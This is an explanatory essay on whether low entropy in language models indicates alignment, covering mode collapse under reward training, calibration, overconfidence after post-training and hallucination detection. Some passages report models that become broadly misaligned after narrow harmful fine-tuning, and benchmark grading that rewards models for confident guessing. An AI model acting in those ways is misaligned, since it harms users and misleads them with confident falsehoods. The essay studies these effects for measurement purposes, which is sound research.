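Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens, and a model gives the first token a probability of 2% and each of the others 99%. The average surprise per token is (3.91 + 39 × 0.01)/40, or about 0.11 nats, for a perplexity of 1.11. That is close to the minimum of 1, but the model would start this refusal in one of every 50 responses. If it complied in the other 49, its failure rate would be 98%. A second model that gave the first token a probability of 95%, and the others the same 99%, would have a perplexity of 1.01. A difference of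 0.10 in perplexity could therefore separate a model that nearly always complies from one that nearly always refuses.

The total probability of the refusal is more revealing than the average per token. It is about 1.4% for the first model and 64% for the second. But there are many ways to refuse, and a model that gives one wording a low probability may refuse in another. To find out how often a model refuses, a developer has to sample its responses and count the refusals.

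## Mode collapse: why training narrows outputs whatever it rewards

Low entropy could still be useful indirect evidence of alignment if training towards good behaviour lowered it and training towards bad behaviour did not. The mathematics of reward training gives little support for this. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a request, and training rewards one of them. At one reasonable setting, worked through below, entropy falls from 1.386 nats to 0.529, whether or not the rewarded response is harmful.

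### The best distribution for a given reward

Developers who train on rewards usually want responses that score well from a model that stays close to the one they started with. They combine the two aims in a single objective:

average reward − β × KL.

Here KL is the KL divergence of the new output distribution from the starting one, and β is the price of moving away. Write p₀(y) for the starting probability of response y, p(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its reward. At the best distribution, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise the score. That is true only if

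r(y) − β ln [p(y)/p₀(y)]

has the same value for every response. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula that Tan and colleagues took as their starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculus in full, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that no other distribution scores as high.

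In the example, each response starts at 25%, one has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. With β = 1/3, exp(r/β) is about 20.1 for the rewarded response and 1 for each of the others. The new probabilities are 20.1/23.1, or 87%, and 1/23.1, or 4.3% each. The entropy is

−0.870 ln 0.870 − 3 × 0.0433 ln 0.0433 = 0.529 nats.

The calculation doesn't depend on the content of the responses. The model now gives the rewarded response 87% of the time, whether that response is a polite refusal of a dangerous request or a set of working instructions.

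| β | Probability of the rewarded response | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 1.386 | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 1.268 | 0.118 |
| 1/3 | 87% | 0.529 | 0.857 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.001 | 1.385 |

### Lower β, larger change

The last column rises as β falls, and it would do so for any reward except one that is the same for every response. Suppose distribution A is the best at a high β and distribution B is the best at a low β. Lowering β makes closeness to the starting model count for less, so if B were closer than A, the change would help A more than B. A already scored at least as well as B at the high β, so it would beat B at the low β, which contradicts B being the best there. B must therefore be at least as far from the starting model as A.

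Dymetman notes that when the starting model gives k responses equal probability, the trained model's KL divergence from it is ln k − H, where H is the trained model's entropy. Any increase in divergence from such a start is therefore an equal loss of entropy.

When a model starts with uneven probabilities, training can raise entropy at first. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, an entropy of 0.325 nats. Rewarding refusals first pushes the model towards an even split, so entropy rises, reaching 0.693 nats when β is about 0.46. Entropy drops below its starting value only when β is under about 0.23, by which point the model refuses more than 90% of the time. Rewarding compliance instead lowers entropy from the first step, so anyone who took lower entropy early in training as a sign of better alignment would pick the wrong run.

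Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, cite an approximation in which entropy likewise falls when reward goes mainly to responses that were already probable, and rises when it goes mainly to improbable ones.

### Collapse among good answers

So far only one response has earned a reward. Mode collapse is the loss of variety when many responses were acceptable, and it is less obvious why training should cause it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain it by comparing two responses, a and b, under the formula for the best distribution. Z cancels out, which leaves

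p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. With β at 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, an extra 0.01 of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A gap that small could come from a quirk of the reward model.

When two responses earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the original model used one correct proof 100 times as often as another, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity results from the objective itself, not from a fault in the software that optimises it.

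Their remedy is to give rare good responses a bonus just large enough to make them as probable as the common ones. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality. So at least some of the narrowing in ordinary training does not improve quality.

Right-or-wrong rewards should narrow outputs less. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman shows that as β goes to zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. In one example with five possible answers, the three right ones rise from 10%, 22% and 18% to 20%, 44% and 36%. Every answer is then right, but entropy falls only from 1.57 to 1.05 nats.

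Real networks can't represent every distribution, however, so training usually produces an imperfect one. Dymetman compares two candidates. The first is right 93% of the time and roughly keeps the original mix of right answers. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher. Its entropy is 0.50 nats, against 1.28 for the first, so lower entropy does go with higher accuracy here. But the ideal model, which is never wrong, has about twice the entropy of the second candidate.

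*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward narrower outputs to maximizing average reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure rather than causing it, and some developers now leave the penalty out.

### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether training narrows outputs even when the rewards contain no information about which responses are good. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded responses at random, and entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

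The cause was clipping, a feature of the training software that keeps training stable. It stops pushing a token once its probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, since the last batch of responses. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can't reach it, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. The upper limit therefore restricts the growth of rare tokens but not common ones. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it keeps rare tokens from falling as far, but with both limits at 20%, the upper one had the stronger effect.

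This bias depends on the model already predicting most tokens with fairly high confidence. At 78% of positions in one Qwen assistant, the top token had a probability of at least 90% before training began. When Park and colleagues ran the same kind of training on a network with random weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by coin flip. Its entropy fell in the runs with clipping, where accuracy on a mathematics test could decline, and rose in the runs without clipping, where accuracy often improved. They argue that concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers helps only when most of that probability is already on right answers, and that on harder problems it can settle the model on a wrong one.

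Park and colleagues found that, with the upper limit switched off, entropy rose under coin-flip rewards but fell when they rewarded correct answers. They attribute the fall to training suppressing wrong lines of reasoning. A fall in entropy during ordinary training can therefore reflect both real learning and a side effect of the upper limit.

The side effect can be large enough to matter. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct answers with and without the upper limit. Removing the limit raised entropy but barely changed average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, which was 38.2% without the limit and 38.0% with it. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. In a smaller model trained under 15 combinations of limits, higher entropy was associated with a higher chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but had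 no clear relationship with average accuracy.

### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues used the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, to measure how much post-training narrows ordinary assistants. A branching factor of two means that the model is as uncertain at each step, on average, as if it were choosing evenly between two tokens. Even a low branching factor can leave many possible responses. At 1.2, a 100-token response has the same entropy as an even choice among about 80 million responses.

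Their main experiments compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 50 responses per prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news writing, stories and prompts made of random characters. Post-training reduced the branching factor by two to five times overall, and by much more at the start of responses, where it could drop from 12 to 1.2. Post-training usually mattered more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. The ratio between base and post-trained models was highest, at about ten, for the random characters. A string of random characters has no obvious good response, so that narrowing is hard to read as an improvement in behaviour.

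Some narrowing is unrelated to post-training, because the branching factor tends to fall as a response gets longer, even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. A long response can therefore have lower average entropy than a short one even when the same model wrote both.

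Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin in a certain style, with words such as "Sure", and that these openings lead to predictable text the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write responses. Whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Because the small model replaced the choices the large one was least certain about, part of the drop could come from skipping those choices rather than from the style of the words. But if a few stock words can remove much of a model's uncertainty, its low entropy is weak evidence about its values, since a word like "Sure" can begin a harmful answer as well as a helpful one.

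A narrow distribution does have a practical benefit, which is that accuracy depends less on the sampling settings. With cautious settings, the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B was hardly more accurate than the base version on science and mathematics questions (78.5% versus 78.0%). With looser settings, the base version fell to 63.5%, while the post-trained version fell only to 75.9%.

The formula for reward training can't explain all of this narrowing, because a large part of it comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards. In one series of models, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then cut it to 2.17. Training on a narrow set of demonstrations could be enough to make a model narrow. Which stage causes the larger drop varies, even between sizes of the same model. In OLMo 2, it was supervised fine-tuning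 in the 7-billion-parameter version (42% against 21% for DPO) but DPO in the 13-billion-parameter version (26% against 15%). *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that DPO also cut average token entropy by 34% in the Zephyr series, and connects the loss of variety between responses to failures in detecting errors.

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes outputs more varied again. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of a model through training. The Think version lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, then became more varied in meaning on most tasks during reinforcement learning. The Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school mathematics during the same stage. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94%. Training usually narrows outputs, but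 how much depends on the data and the starting point.

### Does length distort the comparison?

Post-trained models usually write longer responses than base models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that average entropy per token makes comparisons of diversity misleading because it ignores this difference. They propose Canopy Entropy, which adds up the entropy at every step of a response, including the uncertainty about when to stop, and averages the total over many responses. This equals the entropy of the complete response. The name comes from picturing the possible responses as a tree whose leaves are the finished responses.

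The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing, with 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The instruction-tuned version had a lower branching factor in all 12 comparisons, by 6% to 82%, and lower Canopy Entropy in ten. The two exceptions were in story writing, where Canopy Entropy rose by 2% for Qwen3-8B, which is within the margin of error, and by 29% for Gemma-3-12B.

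The figures for Gemma's stories show how the two measures can disagree:

| Gemma-3-12B, story writing | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 8.68 | 2.16 |
| Average length implied by the results | about 330 tokens | about 1,120 tokens |
| Canopy Entropy | 692 nats | 892 nats |

The tuned model has far fewer options at each step, but it takes more than three times as many steps. Post-training therefore made it more certain about the next word but less certain about the whole story.

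Cheng and colleagues also found that longer responses from base models usually had less entropy per token, which suggests that the responses were becoming repetitive. Tuning raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61.

They also measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, then used a statistical model to relate this to entropy per token, controlling for length, task and prompt. The slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones, so a difference in token entropy is a better guide to a difference in meaning in tuned models. In base models, more of the entropy seems to come from wording or off-task text.

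This is a good reason not to treat a fourfold drop in branching factor as a fourfold loss of ideas, but it doesn't make low entropy a sign of alignment. At average entropy and length, tuned models still had less variety of meaning than base models. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture factual accuracy or what people prefer. A model's remaining uncertainty could be spread across several meaningful answers that are all harmful.

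### Training that makes a model worse

We can test the link between low uncertainty and alignment directly by training a model to behave badly and measuring how its uncertainty changes. Cases of emergent misalignment, where a model misbehaves broadly after narrow harmful training, are suitable for this test. The coding model that Giordani measured is one example.

*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared misaligned models with the originals. The misaligned models were significantly more uncertain, but a control model fine-tuned on benign examples was similarly uncertain. The researchers conclude that uncertainty has more to do with moving a model to a new kind of data than with its alignment.

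Further training can therefore raise entropy as well as lower it. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a model that strongly favours one behaviour becomes less certain at first as training makes another more likely. A few thousand examples on a narrow topic may disrupt a model's behaviour on other topics without replacing it.

The misaligned models did differ in the pattern of their uncertainty. Their token entropies had higher lag-1 autocorrelation, so the entropy at one token better predicted the entropy at the next, and uncertain tokens tended to come in runs. A choice between two synonyms produces a brief spike, but the researchers interpret longer runs as a sign that the model is undecided about something larger, such as whether to behave well or badly. If they are right, the order of a model's token entropies contains information about alignment that the average omits. The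 pattern would still indicate only indecision, so a model fully committed to bad behaviour might not show it.

In the measurements by Giordani, the misaligned model's entropy lay between the assistant's and the base model's whether the texts were harmless, like the first two sets here, or harmful, like the last two:

| Texts | Assistant | Misaligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
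| General instructions | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| Insecure code | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Toxic answers | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.48 |

Giordani interprets the results as an erosion of earlier alignment training, with the model reverting towards its base version. But the entropy comparison has no benign control, and the ICML study suggests that one might have shown a similar rise. Earlier researchers had already made a dataset that would serve as a good control, in which users request the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Training on it did not cause broad misalignment. Giordani used this dataset to compare training signals but did not measure the entropy of a model trained on it. If such a model's entropy rose as much as the misaligned model's, the rise could not be a symptom of misalignment.

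Giordani's tables also show that a model can be certain about what comes next and still give a text low probability. The assistant had the lowest entropy, yet it gave the texts the lowest probability, whether they were harmful or harmless. On TruthfulQA's correct answers, the average log-probability was −77 for the assistant, −43 for the base model and −34 for the misaligned model. The assistant made confident predictions, and the reference answers often differed from them in content or wording. Its own wording may have been just as truthful, but neither its low entropy nor its poor fit to the references can establish that.

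### A common cause

Optimisation produces both low entropy and the rewarded behaviour. Developers mostly reward behaviour they want, so low entropy and good behaviour will often occur together, even though neither causes the other.

Suppose developers have trained 60 of 100 models heavily on good rewards and 10 heavily on harmful ones, and have hardly trained the other 30. Only the first 60 are aligned. Suppose also that 90% of the heavily trained models have low entropy, whatever their reward, and 10% of the rest do. Then 66 models have low entropy, and 54 of them are aligned. Finding that a model has low entropy therefore raises the probability that it is aligned from 60% to 82%.

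Now suppose we already know that a model is one of the 70 that had heavy training. The probability that it is aligned is 60/70, or 86%. If we then find that its entropy is low, the probability is 54/63, which is still 86%. The measurement adds nothing because low entropy is evidence only of heavy training, which we already knew about. We would need to look at the rewards or the responses to distinguish the 54 aligned models with low entropy from the nine misaligned ones.

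## Calibration and confident error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. For example, if it is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, about 40 of them should be right. We can check this directly when the questions have known right answers.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model expresses confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These can differ, and users normally see only the last two. Entropy depends on the token probabilities, so it can fall without any change in how sure the model sounds.

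### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% every time, and model B gives its own 99%. Two standard measures show the difference.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Each model's answers all fall in a single group, with a gap of zero for A and 29 percentage points for B.

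Log loss, the cross-entropy behind perplexity, is here the average surprise at the right answers. It is 0.61 nats for A. For B it is

−(0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01) = 1.39 nats.

The table adds a third model, C, which is 90% confident on 50 of the 100 questions and 50% confident on the other 50. It gets 45 right in the first group and 25 in the second.

| Model | Right answers | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) | ECE |
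|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 0.056 | 1.389 | 29 points |
| C | 70 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0 |

B has less than a tenth of A's entropy but more than twice its log loss. B could be the same network as A, because lowering A's temperature to about 0.18 turns a 70% probability into 99%.

C's lower entropy, on the other hand, reflects a real improvement over A. A calibrated model's log loss on yes-or-no questions equals its average entropy, so of two calibrated models, the one with lower entropy makes better predictions. But checking that a model is calibrated requires the right answers, and anyone who has those can calculate the log loss directly.

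Calibration alone is not enough either. A has no calibration error, but it is equally confident in every answer, so its confidence can't help a user find the 30 mistakes. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and B score 0.5, the same as guessing, and C scores 0.74.

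### What post-training does to calibration

Rewarding a model only for whether its answer is right can encourage overconfidence. Suppose models A and B answer questions that have two possible answers. Both prefer the same answers, which are right 70% of the time, so the alternatives are right 30% of the time. When sampled, A gives its preferred answer 70% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. B gives its preferred answer 99% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 69.6%. Turning A into B would therefore earn more reward, although the preferred answers would still be right only 70% of the time.

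*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also made the models more overconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points, from about 6 to 19. Accuracy depends only on which answer a model rates most probable, so sharpening the probabilities alone could not have raised it.

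Formatting the question as a chat, as ordinary users do, added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The total increase varied widely between models, with expected calibration error rising from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Some of this overconfidence comes from the answer appearing to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with a proposed answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked for it. Putting the answer in the user's message cut ECE by 10 to 26 points on average without retraining, which narrowed the gap with the base models.

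Developers seldom publish the calibration results needed to track this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none.

### Why base models are often calibrated

The probability of a single token is a poor measure of confidence when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over meanings instead. They sampled several responses to each question at a temperature of one and used another language model to reduce each to a short answer, such as "Paris". The model's confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share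 is 70%.

Base models often pass this test without being trained to. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this happens because pretraining minimises log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but gets only 60% right. Its log loss on those questions is 0.696 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673 without changing any of its top answers. Pretraining should find improvements like this if they are easy to learn.

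In free text, making that adjustment means changing the probability of every wording of an answer, starting with the first token. The model therefore needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give before it starts writing. It can have one when asked for the capital of France, but may not for a long calculation, where the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, but not necessarily when they reason step by step. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than log loss. In tests on four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a certain kind of improvement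 in log loss, but they assume rather than prove that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn.

By contrast, *Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 0.65 to 0.28 after instruction tuning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which doesn't predict that base models will be calibrated on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Rising accuracy could also explain the fall. A model that was 90% confident in every answer would show the same change in ECE if its accuracy rose from 25% to 62%. Cataneo tested one small model and does not state which measure of confidence the ECE uses, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that tuning always harms calibration.

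### Grading that rewards guessing

Even a well-calibrated base model will hallucinate, meaning it will state plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a calibrated base model has a minimum error rate, which depends on how often facts appear in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the text it learned from.

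Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading, and the tenth may give "I don't know" less credit than an answer that contains some false statements. Developers who optimise for these scores are therefore rewarding models for guessing.

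The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should abstain.

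### Evidence on the remedies

The incentive argument doesn't establish how much models will change if the grading changes. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with a score equivalent to the one Kalai and colleagues proposed. Their score gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know".

In early experiments, they trained three models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters with either this score or an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, then tested them on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Training with penalties gave a better score in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 per question. This supports the claim that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. However, only one of the six penalty-trained results was above zero, the score for never answering.

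The main experiments used Qwen3-14B with confidence targets of 65% and 85%. Stating the target in the prompt was not enough on its own. The model still answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Four versions of reinforcement learning cut the share of questions answered to between 28% and 46%, and 22% to 31% of those answers were wrong. The differences between the four versions were inconclusive because they varied from one training run to the next.

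A separate filter worked better. Terven and colleagues first asked the original model whether each of its answers was true, and used 500 questions with known answers to convert its response into a calibrated probability. With this filter, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. They then trained an additional scorer on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, which raised the share of questions answered to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers to 14.5%. Recalibrating the original confidence score on the same 8,000 labels made almost no difference, so the gain came from information that the original score had missed.

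The improvement did not fully carry over to NQ-Open. The new scorer still beat the original filter there, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and its average score was slightly worse than the score for never answering. A model's confidence can be reliable on one set of questions and misleading on another.

### Confident errors about known facts

Some wrong answers come with high confidence even though the model can give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these cases, and a follow-up study, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used a wider range of prompts. An answer had to meet three conditions:

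1. The model knew the answer, meaning that it gave the right one in all six attempts with a simple prompt.
2. It gave a wrong answer when the same question came with a different prompt.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer was above a threshold.

The second prompt could lead to a wrong answer even when it wasn't designed to mislead. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

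The studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and answer entropy. For each measure, the threshold for high certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in samples of equal size. "High certainty" therefore doesn't always mean a high probability. For Mistral 7B in one setting of the earlier study, the threshold was a probability of only 0.5.

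In the earlier study, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers to known questions were above the threshold. In the follow-up, the range was 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. Both studies left out questions that the models could not answer, so these percentages do not cover all hallucinations. With the everyday prompts used for these figures, the base models wrongly answered about 4% to 11% of the questions they knew, so confident errors affected roughly 5% of known questions at most.

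Instruction tuning made Mistral's errors more confident. About 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a probability of at least 0.5. In the tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, so a user who trusted only answers at that level would still have accepted them.

The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompt types on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. On average, 41% of the confident errors the base Mistral model made under at least one prompt type in a pair appeared under both, compared with 14% for random samples of its errors. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the confident errors.

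Filters based on certainty missed many of these errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also reject right answers, many of which were given with low certainty. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations did better, especially after extra training on confident errors, but still missed some.

### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy, the name that *Semantic Uncertainty* gave to answer entropy, is a popular way to detect hallucinations. Software flags a question if the entropy of its sampled answers is high. This works well when a model makes up a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The entropy of those answers was ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples.

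The method can't detect an error when all the samples agree, because the entropy is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree on it. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, the chance is 90%. Drawing more samples can reveal an occasional alternative, but is unlikely to reveal one that the model almost never produces.

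Post-training, which lowers the branching factor, can enlarge this blind spot. *The Alignment Tax* measured how often the blind spot matters by drawing ten responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B. On 40% of the questions, all ten responses fell into a single group. Semantic entropy was zero on all of those questions, so its AUROC for detecting errors was necessarily 0.5. Token entropy can still vary when the answers agree, and its AUROC was slightly better, at 0.60.

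The size of the blind spot depends heavily on how developers trained the model. The study compared several models on 200 of the questions:

| Model | Questions with a single group of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% |

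The 40% figure also depends on response length. The study limited most responses to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of single-group questions from 32% to 8%.

The grouping method is another weakness. It puts two responses together when they share enough pairs of adjacent characters, with a cut-off of 0.4 on a scale from zero to one. "It is legal in Texas" and "It is illegal in Texas" score 0.85, so the method would treat them as the same answer. The share of questions whose responses all fell into one group was 40% with this method and 79% with one based on numerical representations of meaning. On the smaller set of 200 questions, the share was 28.5% with the character method and only 6% to 9% with tools that test whether each response implies the other.

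One independent researcher ran the study, testing open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in a compressed format. A small language model graded the answers for correctness, and its grades agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers. The blind spot follows from the definition of entropy, so it doesn't depend on these details, but its size in today's leading models is unknown.

### When low entropy does predict a right answer

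Token entropy was much more useful in mathematics. *The Alignment Tax* gave Qwen3-14B 500 problems from GSM8K, and it solved 84.4% of them. On the half with the lowest token entropy, accuracy was 93.2%. Those percentages imply the following counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-entropy half | 233 | 17 |
| Higher-entropy half | 189 | 61 |

About 55% of the right answers were in the lower-entropy half, compared with 22% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.5, which makes low entropy moderate evidence that an answer is right.

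On TruthfulQA the evidence was much weaker. Even when token entropy was combined with two other signals, keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 55.1% to just 61.0%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Token entropy alone helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in half of the 24 question categories, but in the other half wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones.

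The difference probably comes from how the errors arise. A model that makes an error in a calculation often becomes less certain about the next step. TruthfulQA asks about popular myths, which may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model can repeat one with high confidence. Low entropy is therefore most likely to indicate a right answer when mistakes come from guessing or faulty reasoning.

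Even in mathematics, response length was a better guide than entropy. Accuracy was 96.0% on the half ranked surest by length, and adding entropy to length hardly improved error detection. Entropy may mostly have reflected the difficulty of these problems.

The mathematics result also compares answers from a single model, so it doesn't show that a model with lower average entropy gets more answers right. Models A and B each had 70 right answers. Before using entropy as a filter, a developer would have to measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones for that model and kind of question, and measure it again after any further training.

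## Questions on which a good answer should vary

We can check calibration only on questions that have right answers, and some requests have none. If a user asks for a die roll, 4 is an acceptable reply, but the model shouldn't give 4 every time. If a researcher uses a model to predict how people in a country would answer a survey, the model's answers should be split in the same proportions as theirs. In both cases the model should match a distribution, and it can fail to do so by being too certain.

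Suppose 60% of people would choose one side of a dilemma and 40% the other, and we want a model's answers to divide in the same way. The entropy of people's answers is 0.67 nats. A model that splits 95/5 has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, and its KL divergence from people is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.56 nats.

| Model's split | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
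| 60/40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 40/60 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 5/95 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

When people split 60/40 on a question, their answers have an entropy of 0.67 nats. A model's divergence from people is zero only if it gives the same split, so a model with any other entropy does not match them. Training that moved a model from an even split to 95/5 would cut its entropy by about 0.5 nats and take it further from people's answers. A model can also have the right entropy without matching people, since reversing the 60/40 split leaves the entropy unchanged.

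### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The post-trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 most often, but its replies were much closer to uniform. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions were roughly ten times as far from uniform, or more.

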